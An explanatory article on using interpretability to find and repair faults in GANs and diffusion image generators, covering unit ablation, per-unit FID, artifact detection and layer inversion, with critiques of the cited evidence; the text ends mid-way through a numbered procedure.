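# Using interpretability to debug and improve image generators

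## What is inside an image generator, how it is inspected and how its images are scored

An image generator is a neural network that turns random numbers, often together with a text prompt or a class label, into an image. Engineers design the network and the training procedure, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what image the network produces from a given input. When a generator keeps producing blobs or misspelled signs, engineers therefore usually can't find the mistake by reading the code. With interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, they can look for the cause in the network's own numbers and change the network there. Since 2018, researchers have repaired image generators wholly or partly this way in a modest number of cases. Most of the work concerns two families of generator, GANs and diffusion models.

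### From noise to image

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator G takes a list of random numbers z and outputs an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the image is real. *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (2016) gives the training objective as

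$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when D assigns values near 1 to real images x, and the second when D assigns values near 0 to generated images. Training adjusts D to raise the sum and G to lower it. In theory, training ends when generated images follow the same distribution as real ones, and D can then do no better than output ½ for every image. In practice, it can stall well before that point. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) describes one common failure, mode collapse, in which the generator produces a few prototype images and loses the variety of the real data. After training, only the generator is needed, and it produces a finished image in a single pass.

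A diffusion model takes many small steps instead. Its training begins with real images and a fixed recipe for ruining them with noise, which *Weighted Support Points from Random Measures* (2025) states in one line:

$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\; x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\; \epsilon_t$$

Here x₀ is the real image, εₜ is fresh random noise, and βₜ typically rises from 0.0001 to 0.02. The first step multiplies the image by 0.99995 and the noise by 0.01, and the last step multiplies them by about 0.99 and 0.14. Over a thousand steps on that schedule, the image's weights multiply to roughly 0.006, so almost nothing of the original remains.

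The network learns to undo this. Given a noisy image and the step number, it usually predicts the noise, and that prediction is used to compute a slightly cleaner image for the next step (*Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting*, 2026). To make a new picture, the sampling program starts from pure noise and repeats this step until an image is left. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as running from coarse to fine, with rough structure appearing first and detail later. It also notes that sampling is slow compared with generators that need only one pass. Inspecting the network is harder too, because the same weights run many times per image and the activations at an early step can differ a good deal from those at a late one.

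### Layers, units and activations

Both kinds of network work in layers. Each layer takes in an array of numbers, computes a new array and passes it on. The numbers a layer computes while making an image are its activations. They differ from image to image, whereas the weights stay the same.

Most GANs are convolutional networks, in which the array is a stack of grids. Each grid is a feature map, and the channel that produces it is a unit. Positions in the grid correspond to regions of the picture, so if a map has high values only at the lower left, its unit is responding to something in that part of the picture. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) worked mainly on a layer with 512 units. They write the generator as two parts, r = h(z) and x = f(r), where r is all the activations at the chosen layer. The second part computes the image x from r alone, so anything visible in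 x must already be present in r in some form.

Units at different depths respond to different things. In a 14-layer GAN that generates images of living rooms, Bau and colleagues found almost no units in the first layer that matched an object (two weakly matched the ceiling). In layers 4 to 7, many units matched objects or parts of objects. From layer 10 onwards, units matched materials, edges and colors. Many networks also have normalization steps, which rescale activations to a standard size to keep them in a range the next layer can use.

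Many recent diffusion models replace the convolutional network with a transformer, an architecture that comes from language models. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) describes one of them, the text-to-image model FLUX.1 from Black Forest Labs. At a resolution of 512 × 512 pixels, the model divides a compressed version of the image into a 32 × 32 grid of 1,024 patches and represents each patch as a token, which is a long list of activations. The prompt occupies another 512 token positions. In the first 19 of the network's 57 blocks, image tokens and text tokens have separate weights and exchange information only through attention, the operation that lets each token draw on the others. The remaining 38 blocks process all tokens together.

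Each of these 19 blocks also contains a small network, called an MLP, that transforms each token separately. Attention and the MLP both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. A transformer has no convolutional feature maps, but researchers can make an equivalent by taking the same entry from each token's list and arranging the values on the 32 × 32 grid.

### Ways of looking inside

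The simplest method is to display feature maps as pictures, which can reveal things that the finished image hides. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, saw droplet-shaped artifacts in most images from StyleGAN, a well-known face generator. They found the same droplet in the feature maps even where it was hard to see in the image.

Each layer has hundreds of maps, so inspecting them requires some automation. Bau and colleagues ran a segmentation network over the generated images to label every pixel with a class such as tree, sofa or ceiling. They then enlarged each unit's map to the size of the image, kept the positions above a threshold, and divided the area covered by both the map and an object by the area covered by either. A perfect match scores 1. One unit in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables, across tables of different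 colors, shapes and viewpoints.

They compared these labels with ones from people. Of 512 units in a living-room generator, human labelers agreed on a word for 201, so about two in five were easy to name. The automatic method gave confident labels to 154 of those 201 units. It matched the human word for 104, and most of its other labels were close ("ottoman" for "sofa"). The method finds only what the segmentation network has a label for, which limits its use in debugging because such a vocabulary tends to lack words for artifacts. One unit, for example, responded reliably to white bars at the top and bottom of the image but got no confident label.

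Some faults show up in the size of activations but not in their pattern. To look for them, researchers can plot the average magnitude of each layer's activations at intervals during training. A layer is worth examining if its curve keeps climbing without levelling off or is far from the curves of neighboring layers. The advantage of this method is that it requires no theory of what any unit means, though an unusual curve may be harmless.

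A probe is a small model, often just a weighted sum, that researchers train to predict some property, such as the distance to each part of the scene, from the activations. High accuracy means that the activations contain the information in an easily readable form. For a generator, that can be a weak finding. Bau and colleagues point out that a layer's output has to contain the information about every visible object, so the question is how the network encodes it. A probe's failure can be more informative, since it suggests that the information is missing or is in a form that a simple model cannot extract.

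Probes require the researcher to know in advance what to look for. Sparse autoencoders do not. They start from the observation that a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, and they rewrite the activations in terms of a much longer list of entries, only a few of which are active at once. For a vector of activations a, the autoencoder computes

$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\, a + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{dec}\, s + b_{dec}$$

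where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimizes the error between â and a plus a penalty on the sum of the entries of s. The penalty pushes most entries to zero, so that each vector comes out as a sum of a few columns of W_dec, the learned dictionary. With luck a column corresponds to something a person can name, like cat eyes or a color.

Inspecting an image generator this way takes both effort and luck. Mazur and colleagues, who trained a close relative of the sparse autoencoder on FLUX.1, looked through roughly 2,000 dictionary entries in an exploratory search for their case studies. They also found that their models of the text tokens made twice the error, or needed several times as many active entries, without the number of the denoising step as an input. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) notes that methods that use sparse autoencoders to remove a concept from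 a text-to-image model have mostly treated the layer at which to intervene as a fixed setting or picked it by hand.

### From correlation to cause

A match between a unit's feature map and an object shows that the two occur together, but not that the unit causes the object, so it is not enough to base a repair on. Suppose a unit is active wherever a generated church has trees beside it. Later layers may draw the trees because of that unit. Or an earlier layer may drive both this unit and a group of others that are responsible for the trees, in which case switching off the first unit would not remove the trees.

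The way to tell is to intervene. Bau and colleagues split the activations r into a chosen set of units U and everything else, and left everything else alone. Ablation forces the units in U to zero. Insertion forces them to a constant value k typical of the object. The second half of the generator then draws an image from each version, and the segmentation network measures how much of the object appears. Averaged over many images and locations, the difference is the average causal effect:

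$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{inserted})] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{ablated})]$$

where s_c marks the pixels of object class c. If trees covered 30 percent of the tested locations with the units forced on and 5 percent with the units forced off, the effect would be 0.25, before an adjustment for how common trees are.

Objects usually depend on several units, and there are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512, too many to test. Bau and colleagues therefore gave each unit a setting between 0 and 1 and optimized the settings to make the causal effect large while keeping the settings small. In a generator of conference rooms, switching off 20 units found this way removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on the set. Tables and chairs shrank or thinned out but rarely vanished. Inserting objects also had limits. Forcing on the same "door" units produced a door in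 a suitable style on a building, but nothing in the sky or on a tree. Later layers can evidently cancel a signal that does not fit its surroundings.

Ablation is a crude test because a unit's activation may seldom be zero in normal use. The image may get worse because the later layers receive a combination of activations that never arose in training. A sensible control is to switch off the same number of randomly chosen units and check whether the image changes in the same way. A gentler intervention multiplies an activation by a chosen factor. Mazur and colleagues do this with dictionary entries. A factor between 0 and 1 weakens the entry, a factor above 1 strengthens it, and a negative factor reverses its contribution.

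Even a clean result shows only which component a fault depends on, not why training produced that component.

### Four kinds of repair

The easiest repair is to leave an ablation in place, so that the generator sets the offending units to zero every time it runs. Bau and colleagues did this with twenty units that caused artifacts. The repair requires no retraining and is reversible, but it can only take things away, so it cannot make a generator draw an object it never learned to draw.

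To edit weights, a researcher changes some of the network's stored numbers, often by solving an equation for the new values instead of retraining the network. An edit might change the matrices that bring the prompt into the image computation, giving one phrase a new effect while changing the effects of other phrases as little as possible.

Other faults lie in the design, so engineers replace an operation and train a new network. In StyleGAN, for example, Karras and colleagues removed a normalization step that measured the actual feature maps and added a correction calculated from the weights. This approach requires a full training run. It also makes it harder to tell whether the intended repair improved the images, because every weight in the new network is different. Training several versions that differ by one change at a time helps.

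The last option keeps the network's structure and changes the training objective, the quantity that training minimizes. The same StyleGAN work added a penalty called path length regularization. It encourages a small step of fixed length in the generator's internal code to change the image by about the same amount wherever the step starts. The penalty grows with the square of the deviation from that amount.

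An architectural fix is a change made by hand to the network's structure or operations. The new normalization is a clear example. Permanent ablation also qualifies, but only barely, since forcing a unit to zero is equivalent to deleting its channel. Weight edits don't qualify because they leave the operations the same and change only the numbers used in them. A new training objective doesn't qualify either.

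### Scoring the images

Whether a repair has helped is partly a matter of looking, but researchers also want a number. The usual one is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. Its calculation starts by passing real and generated images through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs, and recording the activations of its last pooling layer. For the real images it takes the mean m_w of these activations and their covariance matrix C_w, which describes how they spread and vary together. For the generated images, 50,000 of them in the original work, it takes m and C. Treating both clouds of points as Gaussian, the distance between them is

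$$d^2 = \lVert m - m_w \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(C + C_w - 2\,(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term measures how far apart the centers are and the second how much the spreads differ. Published FIDs are by convention the squared value d².

In one dimension, suppose the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated ones have mean 1 and standard deviation 2. The covariances are the variances, 1 and 4. The first term is (1 − 0)² = 1. The second is 1 + 4 − 2√(1 × 4) = 1, which is the squared difference between the standard deviations. The squared distance is 1 + 1 = 2. Identical distributions would give 0, and lower is better.

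An FID score means little without knowing the dataset. Heusel and colleagues used their method to train an early convolutional GAN, which scored 12.5 on celebrity faces and 57.5 on bedrooms. FID also fails to detect some flaws, and it combines realism and variety into one number.

Precision and recall separate those two. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real images that the generator can cover. The standard version comes from *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019), which uses a classifier to turn 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images into points. The method draws a sphere around each real point that reaches to its third-nearest real neighbor, and precision is the fraction of generated points that fall inside at least one sphere. Recall is the fraction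 of real points that fall inside spheres drawn the same way around the generated points. A generator that repeatedly drew one flawless face would have a precision of 1 and a recall near 0. Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2022) point out in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* that a model could score perfectly on both by returning its training images, and they treat originality as a separate quality.

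Human preference tests use people's judgments instead of a classifier's. Bau and colleagues had workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site judge whether a modified image looked more realistic than the original, with 1,000 images per method and 20,000 judgments in all. A result of 50 percent means no difference. The answers depend on the question and on what the judges know. In ten of their experiments, Mazur and colleagues showed annotators pairs of images generated from the same random noise, did not reveal which image came from the altered network, and allowed only a fixed set of answers. When three people judged the same pairs, their agreement beyond chance was 0.71 to 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

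## Switching off twenty units that cause artifacts in a GAN

In the earliest and simplest of these repairs, Bau and colleagues (2018) took a trained generator of bedroom images, picked out twenty units that tended to be highly active in images with visible artifacts, and set those units to zero. The generator was a Progressive GAN, which is trained first on small, coarse images and then on larger ones. Its training images came from LSUN, a large collection of photographs sorted by type of scene.

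Bau and colleagues built GAN Dissection to find the units that produce trees, doors and other objects, and the repair was a by-product. The method first matches units to objects and then tests whether the units cause the objects. Both steps need a segmentation network that can label what is being studied, and theirs had no label for artifacts. So for the repair they kept the general idea of each step but replaced its measurements with human judgment and FID. This affects how strong the evidence is.

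### Matching units to objects

Bau and colleagues scored the overlap between a unit u and a class of object c, such as tables, by intersection over union, or IoU:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\left|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \wedge s_c(x)\right|}{\mathbb{E}_z\left|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \vee s_c(x)\right|}$$

The marked region consists of the pixels where r↑, the unit's enlarged feature map, exceeds the threshold t, and s_c(x) is the area that the segmentation network labeled as the object. Both areas in the fraction are averages over 1,000 images. In layer 4 the feature map has only 8 × 8 positions, so each position covers 32 × 32 pixels of a 256 × 256 picture. For each pair of unit and class, the researchers used separate images to choose the threshold that made the marked region most informative about the object. This is the t that maximizes I/H, where I is the mutual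 information between the two yes-or-no maps and H is their joint entropy.

IoU is a strict measure. One dining-room unit scored 0.34 for tables, which means that about half of the marked region and half of the table area overlap if the two have the same total area. A unit needed only an IoU above 0.05 and a pixel accuracy above 0.75 to count as interpretable. At an IoU of 0.05, two regions of equal size share only about a tenth of their area. Even so, in the living-room generator, most raters accepted the automatic label for 149 of the 154 units that had both a confident automatic label and a name that people agreed on.

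The other five show a risk for debugging: the images that activate a unit most can give a wrong idea of what it does the rest of the time. People who had seen the 20 images that activated one unit most strongly called it a sofa unit, but over 1,000 images it matched ceilings more than sofas. Bau and colleagues judged each unit by only ten images when they looked for artifact units.

Objects were also spread over many units. In the living-room generator, 65 of 512 units matched sofas, and in one layer of the dining-room generator, 31 units matched tables or parts of tables.

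### Forcing units on and off

To find a set of units with a large average causal effect δ on an object, Bau and colleagues solved for the units' settings α:

$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_{\alpha}\left(-\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2\right)$$

Here λ determines how heavily the search penalizes large settings. For the "off" image, the program multiplies each unit's activation by 1 − α. For the "on" image, it mixes the activation with a constant k, the unit's average activation at places where the object is present. The search starts from the IoU scores computed in the matching step. At the end, the program keeps only the 20 units with the highest settings.

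Sampling locations at random would reveal little about rare objects such as doors, because most of a picture of a church is sky, grass or trees, where no door will appear whatever the units do. Half of the locations in the search therefore already contained the object, and the other half lacked it but would have contained it if every unit were forced to k.

Switching off 20 window units removed windows from conference rooms, but switching off the same number worked less well in bedrooms, where windows were as hard to remove as tables and chairs were in conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator is less able to leave windows out of bedrooms because building codes require them there, but they did not test this explanation.

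GAN Dissection also traced how a change spreads through the network. Activating the door units at one position in layer 4 caused a small disturbance that grew through the later layers and peaked at layer 12. It grew more on buildings than near trees or sky. The effect of an edit therefore depends on how the later layers process it, which is hard to predict from a unit's own feature map, so repairing a generator by switching units off requires trying the change and inspecting the generated images.

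### Picking out the artifact units

To find the units behind the artifacts, Bau and colleagues generated 1,000 images and, for each of the 512 units in layer 4, displayed the ten images in which that unit was most active. A person then flagged the units whose images had noticeable artifacts. Finding 20 such units typically took ten minutes.

They then set the 20 units to zero and compared the results with the original images. FID fell from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 randomly chosen units instead left it almost unchanged, at 43.17. People judged the repaired image more realistic than the original 72.4 percent of the time, compared with 49.9 percent when random units were switched off.

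*On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a shorter version of the work, gives different numbers. FID falls from 52.87 to 32.11, compared with 52.27 for random units, and the preferences are 79.0 and 50.8 percent. The paper describes almost the same experiment and does not explain the difference. FID falls by a similar proportion in both versions, 37 percent in the longer paper and 39 percent in the shorter one, so the conclusion does not depend on which set of numbers is right. But the absolute values evidently changed by about ten points between two runs or two versions of the experiment, so the decimals are not very informative.

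The control with random units is the strongest part of the evidence because it rules out the possibility that removing any 20 units from this layer improves these images. Together with the preference test, it makes a good case that the flagged set contributes to the artifacts, but it doesn't show that every unit in the set does. Some may have been active in spoiled images without causing artifacts, like the units that are active wherever a church has trees beside it. Bau and colleagues don't report testing the 20 units one at a time. They also don't report forcing the units on in clean images to see whether artifacts appear, although they ran the equivalent experiment for doors and trees.

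Anyone could see from the generated images that some bedrooms looked wrong. Inspecting the network traced the fault to twenty units, which could be switched off without retraining.

### Does the repair beat better GANs?

Bau and colleagues then claim that "this simple manual change to a network beats state-of-the-art GANs models", which is much more than their numbers can support.

The FIDs compare 50,000 real photographs with 10,000 generated images that strongly activated the flagged units, which are the images where the artifacts should be worst. A generator's published FID normally describes random samples, so neither 43.16 nor 27.14 is comparable to one. On random samples, the original generator would presumably have scored better than 43.16, and it may have scored better than 27.14.

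The selection can also affect the score independently of artifacts, because FID compares whole collections of images, and a collection chosen for its activations may contain too many bedrooms of one layout or color. Bau and colleagues acknowledge this kind of skew when they score units one by one. Part of the 43.16 may therefore reflect a lack of variety, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from removing visible defects.

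It would have been easy to test whether the repair helps the generator overall by scoring the same random images before and after switching off the 20 units. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports such a test, so the overall effect is unknown. The supplement has a longer table of ablations, but it starts from the same 43.16 and so refers to the same selected images. Switching off the units might slightly reduce the quality of each clean image, which could cancel the benefit in the spoiled ones. Bau and colleagues say that the artifact-free pixels stay the same, but they support this only with example pictures, not measurements.

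Later in the paper, they write that their method is not designed to compare the quality of different GANs, which is a more accurate account of what they did. The evidence supports the narrower claim that switching off these units improves the images in which they are highly active.

### Letting FID choose the units

In the supplement, Bau and colleagues replaced the human judge with FID. They generated 200,000 images and, for each unit, computed the FID between the 10,000 that activated it most and 50,000 real images. Most units scored well, but a few stood out with high FIDs.

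Of the 20 units with the worst scores, 10 were also on the human list. Two random lists of 20 units out of 512 would share fewer than one on average, so the agreement is far from chance. It is also far from complete. Yet switching off the automatic list worked almost as well:

| Units switched off | FID on the selected images |
|---|---|
| None | 43.16 |
| 20 random units | 43.17 |
| 20 units with the highest per-unit FID | 27.6 |
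| 20 units flagged by a person | 27.14 |
| All 30 units on either list | 26.1 |

The two lists share only half their units, but switching off either one repaired the images nearly equally well, and combining the lists added only about one point. Perhaps the ten shared units cause most of the artifacts. Or perhaps the artifacts depend on a larger group of units, and switching off any sizable part of it is enough. The table doesn't include a test of switching off the ten shared units alone, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

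The automatic list did slightly worse than the list a person made in ten minutes, even though it had the advantage of being chosen with FID, the same metric used to evaluate the results.

Per-unit FID also helped remove false object labels. Some early GANs generate bedrooms so distorted that the segmentation network labels parts of them as sky, ground and buildings. For one such generator, Bau and colleagues excluded every unit with a score of 55 or more before matching units to objects, and the false labels disappeared. Anyone who dissects a generator with serious faults probably needs a similar filter, because the segmentation network's labels are least reliable on the worst images.

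### Do better generators have more interpretable units?

Bau and colleagues compared three versions of the bedroom generator and found that the ones that made better images had more units with a recognizable role, as might be expected if a few bad units can spoil a picture. They measured image quality by sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. As with FID, a lower distance is better.

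| Version | Units matching an object | Part of an object | Material | Total of 512 | Sliced Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Progressive GAN | 74 | 84 | 9 | 167 | 7.60 |
| Discriminator also receives statistics on the variety within a batch | 55 | 128 | 6 | 189 | 6.48 |
| The same, plus normalization at each pixel | 82 | 128 | 16 | 226 | 4.01 |

The total number of matching units rises as quality improves, but the first change had a mixed effect. Units matching whole objects fell from 74 to 55, and the total rose only because more units matched parts. However, the number of classes with at least one unit rose from 24 to 34. The second change added matching units but left the number of classes about the same.

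Three generators are too few to establish a general link, and both changes could have improved the images and the units separately. The number of interpretable units also rose while one generator was being trained, which is consistent with a link but doesn't show whether the units improve the images or the reverse. No experiment in this work increased that number to see whether the images got better. For debugging, a low number might be a reason to look more closely at a generator, but it doesn't identify anything to repair.

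### Weakening units in several layers

Switching off twenty units in one layer is crude. Tousi, Jeong and colleagues at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology tried to refine the method in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (2021). They first measured how common artifacts were by hand-labeling images from three Progressive GANs, and found artifacts in 38.7 percent of the faces, 16.8 percent of the churches and 40.9 percent of the bedrooms. Their criteria were broad enough to include bedrooms without a bed and bedrooms that looked like paintings.

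The GAN's own discriminator could not identify the bad images, so it could not replace inspecting the generator. Its outputs for normal and spoiled faces overlapped heavily and did not track how bad the defect was.

Per-unit FID had weaknesses too. In the church generator, the unit with the fifth-highest FID out of 512 was most active in images that looked natural. Tousi and colleagues therefore looked for a measure tied to the defective region itself. They trained a small classifier on top of an existing image network to separate spoiled, normal and real images. Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the parts of an image that most influence a classifier's decision, then gave them a rough mask L of the defect in each picture. For each unit they marked the positions where its activation was in its top 0.5 percent, a region A, and computed a defective score over the set X of spoiled images:

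$$DS_u = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\frac{|A_u(x) \cap L(x)|}{|A_u(x) \cup L(x)|}$$

This is close to the IoU from GAN Dissection, but it uses a learned mask of the artifact instead of the segmented object. The mask makes up for the lack of an artifact label, but it depends on a classifier that may highlight the wrong thing.

Switching off the 20 units with the highest scores removed some defects, such as shadows, but left others, including a hole in a church wall and a texture fault. The texture fault had its own group of units, and the top 20 did not include all of them. It went away when the researchers switched off 15 texture units they had picked by hand. Switching off progressively more units shrank a stain in one church picture but also degraded the trees and the building.

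Sequential correction spreads the changes over several layers and weakens units instead of switching them all off. It works through the first six layers in order, passing the weakened activations from each layer to the next. In each layer, it takes the 20 percent of units with the highest scores and multiplies their activations by λ(1 − DS), where DS is the score normalized to between 0 and 1 and λ is 0.9. A unit with a normalized score of 0.5 keeps 45 percent of its activation, and a unit with a score of 1 keeps none.

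Tousi and colleagues tested this on 1,000 spoiled images from each generator and computed FID against 1,000 real ones. Samples that small make these values unsuitable for comparison with those of Bau and colleagues, but the rows can be compared with each other:

| Images scored | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoiled images, unchanged | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random units switched off | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
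| Units with high per-unit FID switched off | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Units with high defective scores switched off | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Sequential correction | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Normal images, unchanged | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

The per-unit FID row is the closest thing here to an independent check on the 2018 repair. The repair worked for churches and bedrooms, but it made faces worse than leaving them alone or switching off random units. The check isn't an exact repeat, because Tousi and colleagues worked on layer 6 instead of layer 4 and may have switched off many more than twenty units. They give their setting throughout as a fifth of the units, or about 100 of 512. The larger number might also explain why switching off random units did damage here but not in 2018.

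The last row shows roughly how much improvement was still possible. Sequential correction closed 94 percent of the gap between spoiled and normal images for churches, 64 percent for bedrooms and only 23 percent for faces. The researchers had used the face generator to explore the settings, which should have given faces an advantage, if anything.

Raters judged 500 corrected images from each generator and found improvement in 96 percent of the faces, 86 percent of the churches and about 96 percent of the bedrooms. When they labeled the corrected images afresh, they rated only about half as normal (53 percent of the faces, 54.5 percent of the churches and 46.8 percent of the bedrooms). Tousi and colleagues did not have raters judge images with random units switched off, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from choosing the right units.

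Some of the improvement came from making pictures simpler. In several faces the defect was in the background, but the correction also removed the person's glasses. The researchers suspect that the classifier had learned to associate glasses with artifacts. Other corrections changed the structure of a church or the angle of a face. Tousi and colleagues also show that a user can keep the rest of the picture by restricting the correction to the masked region, but this requires a new mask for every image and no longer repairs the generator itself.

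The method worked poorly on newer designs. On 100 spoiled faces from each model, FID fell from 117.91 to 113.08 for StyleGAN2, a redesign of StyleGAN, and from 145.15 to 143.85 for another GAN. In both cases, the researchers had to score units separately for each image because they found it hard to make one list of bad units for the whole generator.

Another method doesn't require knowing which units cause artifacts. Tousi and colleagues describe earlier work that trained a linear classifier to separate the random inputs that lead to artifacts from those that don't, then moved an input that led to artifacts toward the other group. This leaves the network unchanged but produces a different picture. Tousi and colleagues don't include this method in their results table, so it remains open whether locating the units repairs images better than changing the input.

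### Detecting artifacts without labels

All of these methods need people, a classifier or a large set of real images to identify the bad pictures. In *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, Jeong, Han and Choi (2021) tried to identify such pictures using only the generator's own activations.

Jeong and colleagues studied individual neurons, which are single positions in a unit's feature map. In one face with artifacts, a neuron that helped produce a strange red background was highly active only for inputs very close to the one that had generated the image. A neuron for the mouth stayed active over a large range of inputs. The researchers suspected that a narrow range indicated a problem, since it would mean that the neuron contributed to only a small share of the possible images.

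To measure it, they start from the random input z that produced the image and change one of its numbers at a time, up to 30 in each direction, until the neuron's activation reaches zero. This gives a point p_r on the right and a point p_l on the left. If s_r and s_l are the slopes of the straight lines from the starting point to these two points, then the curvature in that direction is

$$C = \frac{s_r - s_l}{p_r - p_l}$$

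Suppose the activation starts at 6 and falls to zero after a move of 2 in either direction. The slopes are −3 and 3, and C is −6/4 = −1.5. If the activation took a move of 10 to reach zero, the slopes would be −0.6 and 0.6 and C would be −0.06. C is therefore much larger in size for a sharp peak than for a broad one. To get one score per image, the researchers average C over all the numbers in z and then add up the sizes of these averages over the neurons of layer 4, counting only peaks for positive activations and dips for negative ones.

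For each of seven generators, they ranked 10,000 images this way and compared the 1,000 with the highest curvature to the 1,000 with the lowest. They used a realism score, which is higher when an image lies closer to real ones in a classifier's feature space. For the high-curvature group, they then weakened the 100 units with the highest average curvature, using the procedure of Tousi and colleagues.

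| Generator | Random images | Low curvature | High curvature | High curvature, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN, bedrooms | 1.028 | 1.042 | 1.017 | 1.002 |
| Progressive GAN, churches | 1.036 | 1.059 | 1.012 | 1.000 |
| Progressive GAN, faces | 1.076 | 1.132 | 1.011 | 1.018 |
| StyleGAN2, cars | 1.066 | 1.084 | 1.044 | 1.061 |
| StyleGAN2, cats | 1.048 | 1.071 | 1.027 | 1.047 |
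| StyleGAN2, horses | 1.056 | 1.046 | 1.053 | 1.054 |
| StyleGAN2, faces | 1.075 | 1.077 | 1.069 | 1.097 |

The method worked fairly well as a detector. High-curvature images were less realistic than low-curvature images in every generator except the horse one, or six of the seven. The differences are small, but repeated random samples varied by only about 0.004, so most of the differences are real. Jeong and colleagues also found that high-curvature images changed more when the input moved slightly, in all seven generators. This is weaker evidence for the method, because the curvature score already measures how quickly activations change with the input.

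The repair was less successful than the detection. It raised realism clearly for cars, cats and StyleGAN2 faces, slightly for Progressive GAN faces, and hardly at all for horses. For the Progressive GAN bedrooms and churches, it made bad images worse. Switching off 20 hand-picked units had worked well for bedrooms in 2018, so curvature evidently doesn't always find the units that are useful to switch off. Jeong and colleagues think that severe artifacts may need a more sophisticated method than simple ablation. The 100 units they chose could also have been too many for these generators. They report no scores for weakening 100 random units, so even the gains on StyleGAN2 may come partly from weakening activations in general.

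## Finding the objects and concepts that generators leave out

Switching off units can remove a stain from a picture of a bedroom, but it can't add a lamp that the generator never draws. Omissions are also harder to notice than artifacts. Many photographs of churches have nobody in front of the building, so a generated picture without people looks normal. Even ten thousand such pictures show only what the generator does draw, so researchers have to compare them with something else, such as the training photographs, to find out what is missing.

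In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) compared real and generated images in two stages. They first measured how much of each kind of object appeared in each set. Then they took photographs containing an object that the generator seemed to leave out, and searched for the closest picture the generator could make.

### Measuring what is missing

In the first stage, the researchers ran a segmentation network with 336 classes over 10,000 real images and 10,000 generated ones. They then compared the average area of each class in the two collections.

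The missing objects differed from one generator to another. In bedrooms, a GAN trained with a 2017 method called WGAN-GP drew too few beds, curtains and cushions. StyleGAN matched the real photographs on those but drew too few doors, wardrobes and people. Progressive GAN left out people, cushions, carpets, lamps and several types of furniture. Its churches had too few people, cars and fences, and its living rooms lacked coffee tables and ottomans.

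Bau and colleagues defined the Fréchet Segmentation Distance (FSD) to summarize each chart in one number. FSD applies the FID formula to the classes' pixel counts instead of a classifier's activations.

| Images compared with real bedrooms | FSD |
|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 428.4 |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 |
| A second sample of real bedrooms | 5.57 |

The last row shows the sampling error, since two large enough samples of real photographs would score 0. StyleGAN's distance is about four times that error, so its images still differ measurably from the real photographs.

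FSD is easier to interpret than FID because its inputs are the areas of named classes, but it detects small omissions poorly. The first term of the formula squares the differences between the averages, which gives more weight to classes that cover a lot of the picture. A shortfall of 3 percentage points in the average bed area adds 9 to this term. If people cover half a percentage point on average and disappear completely, they add only 0.25, although the second term also reflects the lost variation. The chart of individual classes is therefore more useful for debugging than the total. Recall, the usual measure of coverage, is also a single number and doesn't show which class is missing.

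This stage doesn't require access to the generator's internals, but it does depend on the segmentation network, which may not recognize a badly smeared person. A low count could therefore mean that the generator leaves people out or that it draws them too badly to be recognized, and these two problems would need different repairs.

### Layer inversion

To tell these apart, one can take a photograph x that contains a person and look for the closest image the generator G can produce, ideally by finding the random input z for which G(z) is most like x. Bau and colleagues tried three existing ways of doing this on a 15-layer Progressive GAN. Adjusting z step by step to reduce the difference gave poor results. Training a single network to predict z from the image was only marginally better, and using its prediction as the starting point for the adjustments was still far from satisfactory. Because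 these searches work so poorly, a person missing from the result doesn't show that G is unable to generate one.

They therefore solved an easier problem. As in GAN Dissection, they split the generator G in two, here into several early layers g₁ to g_n and the later layers G_f. They then searched for activations r that make G_f(r) resemble the photograph, instead of searching for z. G makes every picture by computing some r in the early layers and passing it to G_f, so G_f can produce every picture that G can. If no r produces a certain picture, no z does either. But G_f may also produce pictures from activations that the early layers never compute, so a successful reconstruction doesn't show that the whole generator could have produced the picture by itself.

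The procedure, which Bau and colleagues call layer inversion, has five steps:

1. For each layer g_i, train a small network e_i that works backwards, predicting the layer's input r_{i−1} from its output r_i. The training examples come from running the generator on random inputs, so the right answers are known. Training minimizes the error in the predicted input, plus 0.01 times the error that remains after passing the prediction forward through g_i again.
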